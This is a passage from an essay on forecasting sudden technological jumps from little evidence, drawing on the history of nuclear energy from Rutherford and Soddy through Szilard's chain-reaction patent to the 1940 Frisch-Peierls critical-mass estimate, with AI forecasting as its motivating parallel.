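# Forecasting sudden jumps in capability from little evidence

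## What it means to forecast a jump from little evidence

Technology forecasting estimates what machines, materials or methods will be able to do in the future. Most of it concerns gradual change. Engines become a little more efficient each decade and batteries a little cheaper, and a forecaster can do tolerably well by extending the trend. Occasionally, though, performance jumps. The best-known example, given in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), is the atomic bomb. In 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, but by 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as potent. A chemist extending the 1940 trend would have been wrong by a factor of more than two thousand. Some physicists predicted the bomb from a theory and a handful of measurements. Whether others can repeat their success matters today because people are making similar forecasts about artificial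 intelligence (AI), also from little evidence.

A step-change is an advance far larger than the earlier trend on the same measure would have given, so whether an advance counts as one depends on the measure. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that the bomb was a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram but no jump in explosive power per dollar. Even leaving aside the cost of development, one more bomb of the Nagasaki type probably cost more than the equivalent amount of TNT. A forecaster who predicts a jump therefore has to name the measure beforehand, or almost any outcome will fit the prediction.

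A forecaster has a small empirical base when the measurements are few, or when they come from conditions far from the ones in question. Wartime physicists had both problems. A reactor that runs on ordinary uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons, and graphite works well. British and German physicists each measured graphite, got a wrong value (perhaps from impure samples) and rejected it. Ord explains that, with only one reading, they had little reason to suspect an error and measure again. The Americans later corrected the British. The Germans never learned of the mistake, although Soviet physicists had published the correct value in a prominent journal in 1940.

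The other problem, that the evidence came from conditions unlike those that mattered, remained when the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos opened in April 1943. *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the Los Alamos project's history, reports that physicists had by then measured how many neutrons a fission (the splitting of a nucleus) releases only when slow neutrons caused it, whereas the bomb would use fast ones. The difference was extremely unlikely to ruin the design, but no experiment had yet ruled that out.

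### Mechanism, trend and judgement

A mechanism-based forecast feeds a few measured or guessed inputs into a model of how a system works. The model's equations must be right, but the forecast needs no earlier example, so it can cover situations for which nobody has data.

A forecast can be wrong because of its inputs or its equations. *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer* (Reed, 2017) traces both kinds of error in early estimates of the critical mass, the smallest amount of material, in a given arrangement, that can sustain a chain of fissions. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated it at about a pound of uranium-235. The correct figure is 52 kg, and theirs was too low because they assumed too large a cross-section (a measure of how likely a neutron is to cause a reaction in a nucleus). Three years later Robert Serber, lecturing to new arrivals at Los Alamos, overestimated it at 200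 kg. He used too low a figure for the neutrons per fission and, to simplify the mathematics, required that no neutron escape from the core. That condition is too strict, because each fission yields more than one neutron and the chain can continue even if some escape. A better treatment of the surface gives 60 kg with Serber's own inputs, whereas modern inputs with his strict condition give 106 kg, about twice the correct figure.

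A modeller can also overlook a design that would work, so a calculation showing that something is impossible applies only to the designs it included. Soviet physicists calculated in 1940 that a reactor would need enriched uranium, which they had no means of making. They were right about an even mixture of uranium and moderator, the only layout they had considered, but a reactor can run on ordinary uranium if lumps of it are set in a lattice inside the moderator. The Soviet team thought of the lattice almost at once in 1943, after they learned from spies, according to Ord, that the Americans and British were working on reactors of that kind.

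Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past performance and continuing it. The forecaster needs a consistent series of measurements and some reason to believe that whatever drove past progress will continue, but doesn't need to understand how the technology works. This makes the method convenient, but it can miss a jump caused by a new principle, which leaves no trace in the old data. A short series can also fit very different curves. For example, yearly measurements of 1, 2 and 4 fit a quantity that doubles every year and one whose yearly gain grows by one (1, 2, 4, 7, 11) equally well. Ten years after the last measurement, the first would reach 4,096 and the second 79.

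The remaining method is to ask experts for their judgement, either individually or as a panel. Some panels add superforecasters, generalists who have proved accurate in forecasting tournaments. People can consider factors that equations and curves leave out, such as whether a government will pay. The method needs people with relevant knowledge whose errors differ, so that pooling their forecasts cancels some of the errors. Specialists who share training and assumptions may well share errors too. During the Second World War, teams in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all tried to separate uranium isotopes with centrifuges, ran into practical trouble and gave up. After the war, small teams made the centrifuge work with fairly minor changes, and it became about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord attributes the earlier failure mainly to the American and Soviet teams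 settling too early on one basic design. A 1944 poll of the world's isotope engineers would presumably have found near-agreement that centrifuges were impractical, but that agreement would have been weak evidence.

In practice forecasters mix the methods. A forecaster who lacks an input for a model guesses it using expert judgement, and one who continues a curve relies on a theory, often unstated, about why the curve exists. It still helps to identify which method a forecast depends on most, since that is where to look for the error.

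### Thresholds

People mostly improve a technology through small changes, but its performance can still jump. One reason is that some systems have a threshold, a value of some quantity at which behaviour changes in kind. The standard example is a chain reaction.

When a nucleus of uranium-235 splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Each may split another nucleus, escape, or end up in a nucleus that does not split. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. (The University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor*, a textbook chapter, defines it by counting neutrons from one generation to the next.) If k is below 1, each generation is smaller than the one before. One initial fission then leads, on average, to a total of

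1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

fissions, counting itself. At k = 0.9 that makes ten, and the reaction stops. At k = 0.99 it makes a hundred, and the reaction still stops.

Now let k be 2. Successive generations contain 1, 2, 4 and 8 fissions, and after 80 doublings a single generation contains 1.2 × 10²⁴. A kilogram of uranium-235 holds about 2.56 × 10²⁴ nuclei, as Intel Today's *The Los Alamos Primer* (2017) points out in correcting a slip in Serber's lecture notes, so about 80 generations are enough to fission the whole kilogram if it stays together. With about ten billionths of a second between generations, this takes just under a microsecond.

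k does not have to change much. At k = 1.1 the chain needs about 580 generations to reach 10²⁴, which still takes only about six microseconds. Raising k from 0.9 to 1.1, an increase of about a fifth, takes the total from ten fissions to as many as the material can supply before it flies apart.

k itself rises smoothly, without a jump, as metal is added. Uranium-235 yields about 2.6 neutrons per fission, so k passes 1 once roughly 38 per cent of them split another nucleus. Neutrons arise throughout a lump of metal and leak out through its surface. A bigger lump has less surface for its volume, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. For a long while, adding metal seems to have little effect.

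Reactor operators routinely predict a threshold from measurements taken below it. A reactor below the threshold that contains a steady source of neutrons multiplies that source by the same 1/(1 − k). DOE's *Effect of Reactivity Changes on Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), part of a US Department of Energy training handbook, gives an example in which a source of 1,000 neutrons a second produces a level of 2,500 at k = 0.6 and 71,400 at k = 0.986. If k rises in equal steps from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9, the multiplication is 3.3, 5 and then 10. A person fitting a curve to those three numbers might guess 20 or 30 for the next step, but at k = 1 the formula has no finite value. The inverses of the three numbers are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a series that reaches zero one step later. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) describes plotting this inverse against the height of the control rods. Operators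 do not need to know the strength of the source, because they divide an initial count rate by the current one. Somebody who knows which quantity to plot can find the threshold from the same measurements that mislead a curve-fitter, but that knowledge can only come from understanding the mechanism.

Crossing the threshold does not determine the size of the explosion. As the core heats up, it expands, its density falls, and the chain reaction stops. At k = 2, half of all the fissions happen in the last generation, so a core that blows apart ten generations early releases about a thousandth of the energy. Reed estimates that a core of two critical masses can tolerate about a centimetre of expansion, and that at most a few per cent of the material splits.

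### Gaps between sources of energy

A nuclear bomb is so much stronger than a chemical one because each reaction in its chain releases far more energy. Thresholds do not explain the difference, since older explosives also depended on chain reactions, as Grace observes. A chemical reaction rearranges the outer electrons of atoms and yields a few electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single particles). A fission rearranges the nucleus and yields about 200 million electronvolts. Uranium atoms are heavy, so the advantage per kilogram is smaller than the advantage per reaction, but a kilogram of uranium-235 still contains as much energy as about 20,000 tons of TNT, which is 20 million times its weight.

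Engineers had no energy source between the chemical and nuclear scales, so even an inefficient nuclear bomb was bound to land far above the old trend. The Hiroshima bomb split only about 2 per cent of its uranium, yet each kilogram of uranium in the bomb released hundreds of thousands of times the energy of a kilogram of TNT.

Grace argues that the critical mass did not also cause this jump, although it rules out small, weak nuclear weapons that could have filled the gap. Nobody knew that concentrating fissile uranium was important until after the discovery of fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first detonation. Even if nuclear weapons had grown stronger gradually over those years, the world would still have seen about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. The argument seems right about the size of the jump, but the threshold did affect the evidence. A lump below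 the critical mass does not explode even weakly, so the designers could not start with a miniature bomb and scale it up. They had to reason from laboratory measurements to the full-sized weapon, which is a large part of why they had so little empirical evidence.

### Four questions in one forecast

"There will be a jump" can mean at least four things: that the jump is possible, that it will have a certain size, that it will come by a certain date, and that it will cost a certain amount. A forecaster can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another. For instance, the British MAUD report of 1941 underestimated the yield of an atomic bomb (its energy, given as a weight of TNT) by a factor of about 4 and the cost of the plant by a factor of more than 40, according to Ord's figures. A single overall grade would hide what is most useful in the report.

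The questions also call for different evidence. The energy released per fission is direct evidence about size, but almost no evidence about whether anyone can start a chain reaction. Physics alone cannot determine the date, which also depends on political decisions about funding. A forecaster in 1940 would have had to predict such a decision by Franklin Roosevelt. The American programme spent about $15 million in its first three years or so of government support and about $1.8 billion in the next three.

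People often confuse whether something is possible with how much it would cost. In 1939 the physicist Niels Bohr said that nobody could make an atomic bomb without turning the United States into one huge factory. He was estimating the cost, although his remark sounds like a claim that a bomb was impossible. His estimate was too high, since at its peak the project took 0.4 per cent of the country's GDP and 0.2 per cent of its workforce. The confusion was expensive for governments. Ord compares their position to an auction in which every bidder pays and a bid that turns out too low buys nothing. Because the cost was uncertain by orders of magnitude, knowing that a bomb could work was very valuable, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme as soon as the bombing of Hiroshima proved it.

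### Hindsight selection

Any study of past forecasts has to account for people's tendency to remember the forecasters who were right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over some decades 200 people each predict a different technological jump. Ten of the jumps occur, along with two that nobody predicted. A historian who starts from the twelve jumps correctly finds that ten were predicted, and concludes that foresight is common. But a minister deciding whether to believe the next prediction needs the base rate, which is the share of such predictions that come true, and that is ten in 200.

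Ord concedes that his list of the individuals who shaped the bomb has a bias of this kind. It leans towards people who turned out to have large effects, so it is a poor guide to what a dedicated person could have expected beforehand. The same applies to whole technologies. Nuclear energy attracts students of forecasting because it arrived spectacularly. It can show how a forecast from little evidence succeeds and what errors even successful forecasts contain, but not how many equally confident forecasts failed. Counting those requires predictions written down and dated before anybody knew the outcome, including predictions about machines that nobody ever built.

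## Nuclear energy foreseen without a way to release it, 1903 to 1938

Physicists had a fair idea of how much energy atoms hold about 35 years before anybody knew how to release it in bulk. The first estimate came from Montreal, where physicist Ernest Rutherford and chemist Frederick Soddy were studying radium. In *Radioactive Change*, Rutherford and Soddy (1903) argued that a radioactive atom breaks up, throwing out a fast particle and turning into an atom of another element. They could therefore calculate the energy in a gram of radium without waiting thousands of years for it to decay.

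### The energy in a gram of radium

They started from radium's alpha rays, a stream of heavy, positively charged particles that carry over 99 per cent of the energy radiated, and not from the heat that radium gives off. Rutherford had bent the rays with electric and magnetic fields. From the bending he worked out their speed, v, at 2.5 × 10⁹ centimetres a second (a twelfth of the speed of light), and the ratio of their charge to their mass, e/m, at 6 × 10³ in the units of the day. A particle's energy of motion is ½mv². Nobody could weigh a single particle, but the same energy can be written as

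½ × v² × e ÷ (e/m)

and J. J. Thomson had already measured the charge, e. The result was about 10⁻⁵ ergs per particle. Rutherford and Soddy took a gram of radium to contain about 10²⁰ atoms, so one particle from each would carry off 10¹⁵ ergs in all, or 24 million calories. They knew of five successive stages in the decay, each with at least one particle, and so put the minimum at 100 million calories per gram. The true figure, they thought, might lie between one and ten billion. Burning hydrogen in oxygen, the most energetic chemical reaction known for its weight, gives about 4,000 calories per gram of water. Radioactive change therefore released at least 20,000 times as much energy as any chemical change, and perhaps a million times as much.

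Rutherford and Soddy's figure for the energy per particle was nearly right, but a gram of radium contains about 27 times as many atoms as they assumed, so their minimum was far too low. With modern values, a gram of radium and its decay products release about 3.6 billion calories in total, close to a million times the figure for hydrogen. The forecast was still correct because they published a range that included this value.

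They estimated that a gram of radium radiated 15,000 calories a year, a figure they knew to be low. At that rate, a kilogram would supply only about two watts, and neither heat, chemicals nor any other treatment that experimenters had tried changed the rate. They wrote that radioactivity lay "wholly outside the sphere of known controllable forces", though they added that somebody might eventually learn to control it. They could therefore estimate how large a jump might be, but they knew no way to bring it about and had no basis for predicting when it would happen.

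In the same paper, Rutherford and Soddy went further and argued that all atoms probably hold such a store of energy. Radium behaves like an ordinary element in chemical reactions, so they saw no reason to think that only radioactive elements had it. They suggested that this energy might explain why the Sun keeps shining, and they were right to look inside the atom for the Sun's energy. But their claim overstated how much of the energy could be used as fuel, because some nuclei, such as those of iron, release none whether one splits them or joins them together. The energy inside an atom sets an upper limit on what an engineer can extract, and the amount available may be far lower.

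Some eminent physicists doubted that radium atoms were breaking up at all. Lord Kelvin was ready to accept the idea in 1904 but found the evidence unsatisfactory by 1907. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature*, the physicist Oliver Lodge suggested in a letter to *The Times* that Kelvin would change his mind if he read the evidence. Kelvin replied that he had read Rutherford's book and remained unconvinced.

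### Wells's atomic bombs

Soddy gave six public lectures on the subject at Glasgow, which became a book, *The Interpretation of Radium* (Soddy, 1909). H. G. Wells read it and dedicated his novel *The World Set Free* (1914) to it. In the novel, a scientist discovers in 1933 how to make heavy elements radioactive at will. Engines run on atomic energy from 1953, and a war follows in which airmen drop "atomic bombs" by hand.

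Wells was right that heavy elements could supply the energy, that aircraft would carry the bombs and that the bombs would leave contamination behind. He was wrong about how they would explode. His bombs contain an invented element that, once started, releases half its energy in 17 days, half the remainder in the next 17, and so on. They are small and burn indefinitely, according to *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In a real bomb, the chain reaction lasts about a microsecond.

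Wells made this mistake because radioactive decay was the only mechanism he had. Each atom decays independently of its neighbours, and Rutherford and Soddy had stressed in 1903 that the rate depends on the amount of material and not on its concentration. Twice as much radium gives twice as much radiation, however it is piled up, and no amount of it forms a critical mass. Wells could imagine the decay speeding up, but nothing in Soddy's science would have suggested a threshold to him.

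Wells's date deserves little credit as a forecast, although it was only a year before Frédéric Joliot and Irène Curie first made ordinary elements radioactive, in 1934. He had no evidence about timing and had to choose some year for the novel. He also had the engines come before the bombs, the reverse of what happened. AI Impacts is unsure whether he meant the book as a warning.

### Why Rutherford said "moonshine"

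By 1933 physicists could break up nuclei by firing particles at them. On 11 September Rutherford, the leading figure in the field, reviewed the work at a meeting of the British Association in Leicester. According to *Atomic Transmutation*, he warned that hopes of getting power this way were "the merest moonshine". A press cable in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported a stronger claim, that experiments had *proved* the hopes to be moonshine. Experiments had shown only that the existing methods used more energy than they released.

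These experiments used far more energy than they released. At the same meeting John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton described a machine that gave protons (hydrogen nuclei) an energy of 0.7 million electronvolts. A proton that enters a lithium nucleus splits it into two alpha particles, which fly apart with about 17 million electronvolts, roughly 25 times the proton's own energy. But nuclei repel protons, and nearly all the protons in a beam lose their energy to the target's electrons without reaching a nucleus. To break even, one proton in 25 would have had to split a nucleus. Fewer than one in a million did, so the beam delivered at least 40,000 times as much energy as the reactions released.

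Better machines could hardly have closed a gap of that size, and Rutherford was right about every method then in use. But his conclusion was broader than the arithmetic supported. The arithmetic applies only if the experimenter must supply the energy for each reaction separately. In a chain reaction, only the first reaction would need outside energy.

By 1933, physicists also had the neutron, which nuclei do not repel because it has no electric charge. James Chadwick had discovered it in 1932, and the *Nature* report called it a powerful weapon for future research. But experimenters at the time made neutrons by bombarding beryllium with alpha particles, so making each one took far more energy than it was likely to release.

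### Szilard looks for an element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, read about the speech in *The Times*. Hargittai, in *Leo Szilard*, recounts that he was thinking it over on a walk through London when he saw a way round the problem. If some element gave out two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the multiplication factor, k, could exceed 1, and a large enough lump of the element would sustain a chain reaction. In the recollection that The New York Review of Books quotes, Szilard described an element that neutrons would "split", though he may have chosen that word with hindsight. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilard was then imagining a milder process, in which a neutron makes an atom radioactive and the atom later gives off one or two neutrons. Physicists expected a nucleus to gain or lose a particle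 or two, not to break in half.

Szilard applied for a British patent in March 1934 and expanded it over the following year. One of his schemes has two steps:

carbon-12 + double neutron → carbon-13 + neutron

beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + double neutron

Each round releases about 3.3 million electronvolts. But it starts with one double neutron and ends with one, so k can never be more than 1, and the loss of even a few neutrons would stop the chain. Besides, two neutrons do not stay together as a stable particle. He also proposed a simpler reaction:

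beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + neutron + neutron

This reaction does multiply neutrons, but it absorbs about 1.7 million electronvolts each time, so the neutrons it produces soon have too little energy to repeat it.

Beryllium was a reasonable guess given the figures available. A physicist who knew Szilard recalls on Web of Stories that nobody yet knew atomic masses accurately, and that Szilard thought beryllium's last neutron had no energy holding it in place. The accepted mass of helium was wrong, which made stable beryllium appear unstable. When physicists corrected the mass, the reason for choosing beryllium disappeared.

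His next candidate was indium. (Wellerstein calls it iridium and Hargittai mentions iodine, but Szilard's experiments were on indium.) With T. A. Chalmers he found that indium, which has two natural isotopes, decayed at three different rates after neutrons struck it. If each isotope simply absorbed a neutron, one would expect two rates. The third might have meant that neutrons were knocking other neutrons out of the nucleus, which he needed for a chain reaction. Further experiments showed that some indium nuclei had merely entered a long-lived excited state. At the end of 1938 Szilard gave up on the chain reaction and wrote to the British Admiralty to suggest withdrawing the patent. Within weeks he heard that chemists in Berlin had found uranium splitting in two.

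Szilard's first patent application originally named uranium and thorium as elements whose nuclei might release energy by breaking up, in a chain reaction carried by ordinary single neutrons. He later removed the passage. It was the best guess in the file, although he had no experiment to support it and was not thinking of fission.

### Noddack's suggestion

Ida Noddack, a German chemist, proposed the idea of fission in 1934. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome had bombarded uranium with neutrons and believed that they had made new elements heavier than uranium. Noddack objected that they had compared their products only with elements close to uranium. She suggested that the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces, which would be known elements much lighter than uranium.

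Noddack was right, but she offered no proof and her paper had little influence, as Ord notes. For four years, Fermi's team and others went on splitting uranium without realising it. A chemist could have tested her idea by looking for lighter elements among the products, but apparently nobody, including Noddack, seriously tried. Most physicists must have thought it far-fetched that a slow neutron could break a nucleus that had resisted much more energetic particles.

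By the end of 1934, Noddack had proposed fission and Szilard had proposed a chain reaction, but neither had proposed both. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau also thought of the chain reaction that year but did not publish it. According to Ord, Szilard and Landau were the only people to see the possibility in the six years before physicists learned of fission. Three more saw it independently within about a week of learning of fission. The chain reaction was evidently easy to think of once a suitable reaction was known, and the obstacle had been discovering fission.

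### What the patent did

People have studied Szilard's story to learn whether early warnings about a technology can do any good. Katja Grace examined it in *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* summarises her findings and cautions that nobody had independently vetted them. She credits Szilard with several important predictions that came true, including that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and that it could produce bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. She is unsure whether he meant the patent to keep the idea secret or to bring it to the military's attention, and concludes that it did neither.

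Szilard tried to interest the authorities. According to the passages that AI Impacts quotes from the study, the War Office declined to keep his patent secret, but the Admiralty accepted it in February 1936, after he wrote that the process could lead to bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". No research programme followed. Wellerstein thinks Szilard was hoping for one, since a secret military patent would at least force technical experts to read it. The secrecy achieved little because the file did not contain the missing fact that uranium undergoes fission. When that became public, other physicists worked out the rest themselves.

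In 1935 Szilard also proposed that physicists restrict publication of dangerous results, sharing them only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that people would think such a step premature until it was too late. Leading British physicists responded coolly, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. They disliked secrecy, suspected that he wanted the patent for money, and thought his chain reaction unworkable. They were right that none of the mechanisms he was then considering would work.

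Wellerstein concludes that there was no good reason in 1934 to think Szilard's idea would work. He thinks the patent's main benefit was keeping Szilard interested, so that in 1939 Szilard understood the importance of fission sooner than almost anyone.

### Possibility, size, date and cost

Of the four questions, the forecasters did best on size. Szilard's estimate of "very many thousand times" was about right for a weapon that turned out to be 4,500 times as potent as TNT, even though he had the wrong reaction in mind. Very different nuclear reactions release energy on roughly the same scale, so an estimate of size could be about right despite a serious mistake about the mechanism. Weight for weight, his carbon and beryllium scheme would have released about a fifth as much energy as fission does.

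It was much harder to judge whether the jump was possible. Szilard argued that if some element released more neutrons than it absorbed, a chain reaction would follow. The reasoning was sound, but in 1934 he had no evidence that such an element existed. Only one isotope found in nature in any quantity can sustain a chain reaction, and it makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. If nuclear physics were slightly different, there would be no such isotope, and Szilard would be forgotten, like many others who predicted jumps that never came.

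Nobody had a sound basis for predicting a date. AI Impacts thinks it plausible that Szilard expected nuclear weapons to take at least 15 years, although he left no clear estimate. They took about 11 years from his patent. Szilard had thought harder about the subject than anyone else, and he gave up just as the missing discovery arrived, so even close attention to the field would not have revealed how near the discovery was.

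Nobody could work out what a bomb would cost before knowing what it would be made of, but the cost of looking for a suitable element was easier to estimate. There were about ninety elements to try, and an experimenter could test them with a neutron source and a detector. Yet Szilard was little known among nuclear physicists and found little support for a major project, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history. A small chance of such a large result could still have justified a modest grant, even though the doubters may well have been right that he would probably fail.

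Money might not have been enough for Szilard to succeed. Fermi's team worked with uranium and missed fission, and Wellerstein does not rate Szilard highly as an experimenter. But Szilard would have been looking for extra neutrons, which uranium does emit, and he could have detected them without knowing why uranium emitted them. They are hard to pick out, because the experiment needs many other neutrons to start the reaction. Weart writes that Szilard had not quite reached uranium in his search when the news of fission arrived.

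## From a few measurements to an estimate of a bomb, 1939 to 1941

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, discovered that neutrons had turned some of their uranium into much lighter elements. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks. A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split into two large pieces, releasing some of the energy that physicists had known about for 35 years. Whether fission could power a bomb depended on quantities nobody had measured, such as how many neutrons each fission releases and how readily those neutrons cause further fissions. Over the next three years physicists guessed or measured these quantities, and their estimates of the uranium needed for a chain reaction ranged from 44 tons to about a pound.

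### Fermi's ten per cent

Szilard, who had just given up his own search for a chain reaction, heard the news in January 1939 from Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian physicist at Princeton. Heavy nuclei contain more neutrons for each proton than lighter ones do, so the two fragments would start with too many neutrons, and Szilard thought they must release some. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he describes trying to persuade Enrico Fermi, by then at Columbia University, to keep the idea secret. He sent the message through Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, and Fermi replied "Nuts!"

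Szilard and Rabi went to ask Fermi why. Fermi said there was only a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow. When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote if it means they might die of it, and that a patient gets excited when a doctor gives him a 10 per cent chance of dying of pneumonia.

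Szilard thought this conversation marked the difference between them from then on. Both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi that meant playing down the possibility, and to Szilard it meant assuming that the chain reaction would work and taking precautions. They could have agreed on the probability and still disagreed about this. A physicist deciding what to believe can reasonably set aside an idea with a one-in-ten chance until somebody tests it. A person deciding whether to take precautions has to weigh that chance against the harm. If secrecy costs one unit and would prevent a loss of a thousand, a 10 per cent chance of the loss is worth a hundred units, and secrecy is a bargain. (Szilard told the story himself, years later, so the exact words may not be reliable.)

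Finding out whether fission released neutrons took little money or time. Radium inside a block of beryllium produces slow neutrons, whereas fission produces fast ones, so any fast neutrons would have to come from the uranium. Szilard's wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was that the experiment would work, but a less wealthy friend lent him $2,000, and he rented a gram of radium. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi's team, using Szilard's source, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris also detected them. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, all three groups found about two neutrons released for each one absorbed.

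By early 1940, two separate measurements had put the number of neutrons released per fission at 2.3. The modern figure for fast neutrons is 2.57, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, a history by the Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick (2021), so the early value was only about a tenth too low. One neutron from each fission has to replace the neutron that caused it, so growth depends on the surplus over one. The early value gave a surplus of 1.3 instead of 1.57, which is still a small error compared with the ones that followed.

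In the spring of 1939 Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson tested uranium in water and found that it gave off more neutrons than it absorbed. They were inclined to conclude that uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction. George Placzek, a visiting physicist, told them they were wrong. Water absorbs neutrons too, so they would have to use less of it, but with less water the uranium would absorb more neutrons without splitting. Their result was correct for the mixture they had tested, but it did not show that a chain reaction was possible with uranium and water. Szilard began to consider graphite instead of water.

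The neutron counts soon became public. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay his paper, but changed his mind when he learned that Joliot-Curie's group had already sent its result to *Nature*. The French group published in March and April. According to Ord, German officials had held a secret meeting on fission and started a project in their war office by the end of April.

### Kilograms and factories

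Niels Bohr argued early in 1939 that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 per cent of the natural metal. The rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting unless they are fast. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so separating them takes an enormous amount of work. Bohr therefore said that a bomb would mean turning the United States into one huge factory. After seeing the scale of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme, he joked that he had been right.

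Ord explains why opinions about cost differed so widely. The cost of a bomb depends on how many kilograms of uranium-235 it needs, multiplied by the cost of separating each kilogram, and in 1939 nobody knew either number. If each might be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction, their product might be wrong by a factor of 900. Bohr's remark therefore depended on a critical mass that nobody had calculated.

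Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie, published the first estimate of a critical mass in May 1939. He calculated 44 tons for a bare sphere, or 13 tons inside a reflector (a layer of material that bounces escaping neutrons back). Perrin was considering ordinary uranium, although Ord describes these as figures for uranium-235. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) recounts that his calculations reached Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee at Birmingham, and that Frisch, by then also a refugee there, responded by asking what would happen with uranium-235 alone. The estimate then fell from tons to grams, mainly because Frisch had asked about a different material. Perrin's method was correct, according to *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025), although he did not choose the best way of representing the reflector.

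Peierls had already tried to improve on Perrin. He published his own formula in October 1939 but put no numbers into it, because he had no reliable measurements. Reed, in *Rudolf Peierls' 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication*, wonders whether Peierls would have published the formula if he had known how small a critical size it might give.

### The 600-gram estimate

Frisch and Peierls were both enemy aliens under British rules, so the authorities kept them away from radar but let them work on nuclear physics, which seemed less sensitive. In February 1940 they put numbers into Peierls's formula, and in March they sent the government a secret paper, *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940). They first explained why slow neutrons could not produce a powerful explosion. Slow neutrons multiply in steps of about a ten-thousandth of a second, so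 the uranium would blow apart after releasing only about as much energy as ordinary explosives. Fast neutrons multiply some 25,000 times faster. In ordinary uranium, uranium-238 would absorb too many of them, but nearly pure uranium-235 would contain very little uranium-238.

They then estimated the critical mass. A neutron travels an average distance, called its mean free path, before it hits a nucleus. They assumed that almost every hit causes a fission and that each fission releases 2.3 neutrons. With these assumptions, Peierls's formula makes the critical radius 0.8 times the mean free path. The path itself depends on how tightly the metal packs its atoms and on the cross-section, which is in effect the size of the target that each nucleus presents. Physicists measure it in barns, and one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. With a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre and a cross-section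 of 10 barns, the calculation runs:

mean free path = 2.6 cm

critical radius = 0.8 × 2.6 = 2.1 cm

critical mass = (4/3) × π × 2.1³ × 15 ≈ 600 grams

Nobody had enough separated uranium-235 to measure its fission cross-section for fast neutrons, so the 10 barns was a guess. Mark Chadwick thinks it came from an experiment in Paris that found 10 to 11 barns for ordinary uranium. That experiment counted collisions of every kind, and in nearly all of them the neutron bounced off. But Frisch and Peierls believed that every collision with uranium-235 caused a fission, which would make the total cross-section and the fission cross-section the same. The modern figure for fission is about 1.2 barns.

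An error in the cross-section produces a much larger error in the mass. If the assumed cross-section is twice the true one, the calculated mean free path and critical radius are half what they should be. The calculated mass is then an eighth of what it should be, because volume depends on the cube of the radius. The guess of 10 barns was about eight times too high. With the correct cross-section and nothing else changed, Frisch and Peierls would have calculated a mass 8³, or roughly 500, times larger, which is about 300 kg.

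Mark Chadwick's figures give a modern critical mass of 46 kg for pure uranium-235. Reed has given both 45 and 52 kg, a difference too small to matter here. The memorandum's estimate was therefore too low by a factor of about 77 rather than 500, because its other errors together raised the estimate by a factor of about seven. The most important was leaving out scattering. A neutron that bounces from nucleus to nucleus takes longer to reach the surface and has more chances to cause a fission, so a smaller lump is enough. Frisch and Peierls also used too low a density, which alone raised their answer by a factor of 1.6, and slightly too few neutrons per fission.

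An error in the fission cross-section changes the estimated mass less when a physicist has a separate, correct figure for scattering. The critical radius then varies inversely with the square root of the fission cross-section, so the mass varies inversely with roughly its 1.5 power instead of its cube. Doubling the cross-section lowers the mass by a factor of about 2.8 instead of 8, before smaller corrections. This is partly why later estimates were more stable.

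### Was the memorandum right by luck?

Physicists still disagree about how much credit the memorandum deserves, including for Peierls's mathematics. *Predictions of critical radii* compares at least seven calculations from 1939 to 1945 and concludes that Peierls tried to improve on Perrin's method but did worse. Reed considers Peierls's model accurate and quite general. Peierls had one formula for materials that barely multiply neutrons and another for those that multiply them strongly, and uranium-235 falls between the two. When Reed put modern inputs into both formulas and averaged the radii, the mass was 14 per cent above the standard theory's result. Used alone, one formula gives a mass about 15 per cent too low and the other about 50 per cent too high. Even the larger of these errors is very small compared with the memorandum's error of a factor of 77, nearly all of which came from its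 inputs.

The inputs are harder to defend. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026), a paper in the *European Physical Journal H*, calls two of the assumptions "physically wrong". Frisch and Peierls ignored scattering, which physicists knew to be large, and they used a fission cross-section of 10 barns, 20 times the value known in 1940. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, agrees that the cross-section was far too high but argues that the choice "was not unreasonable at the time".

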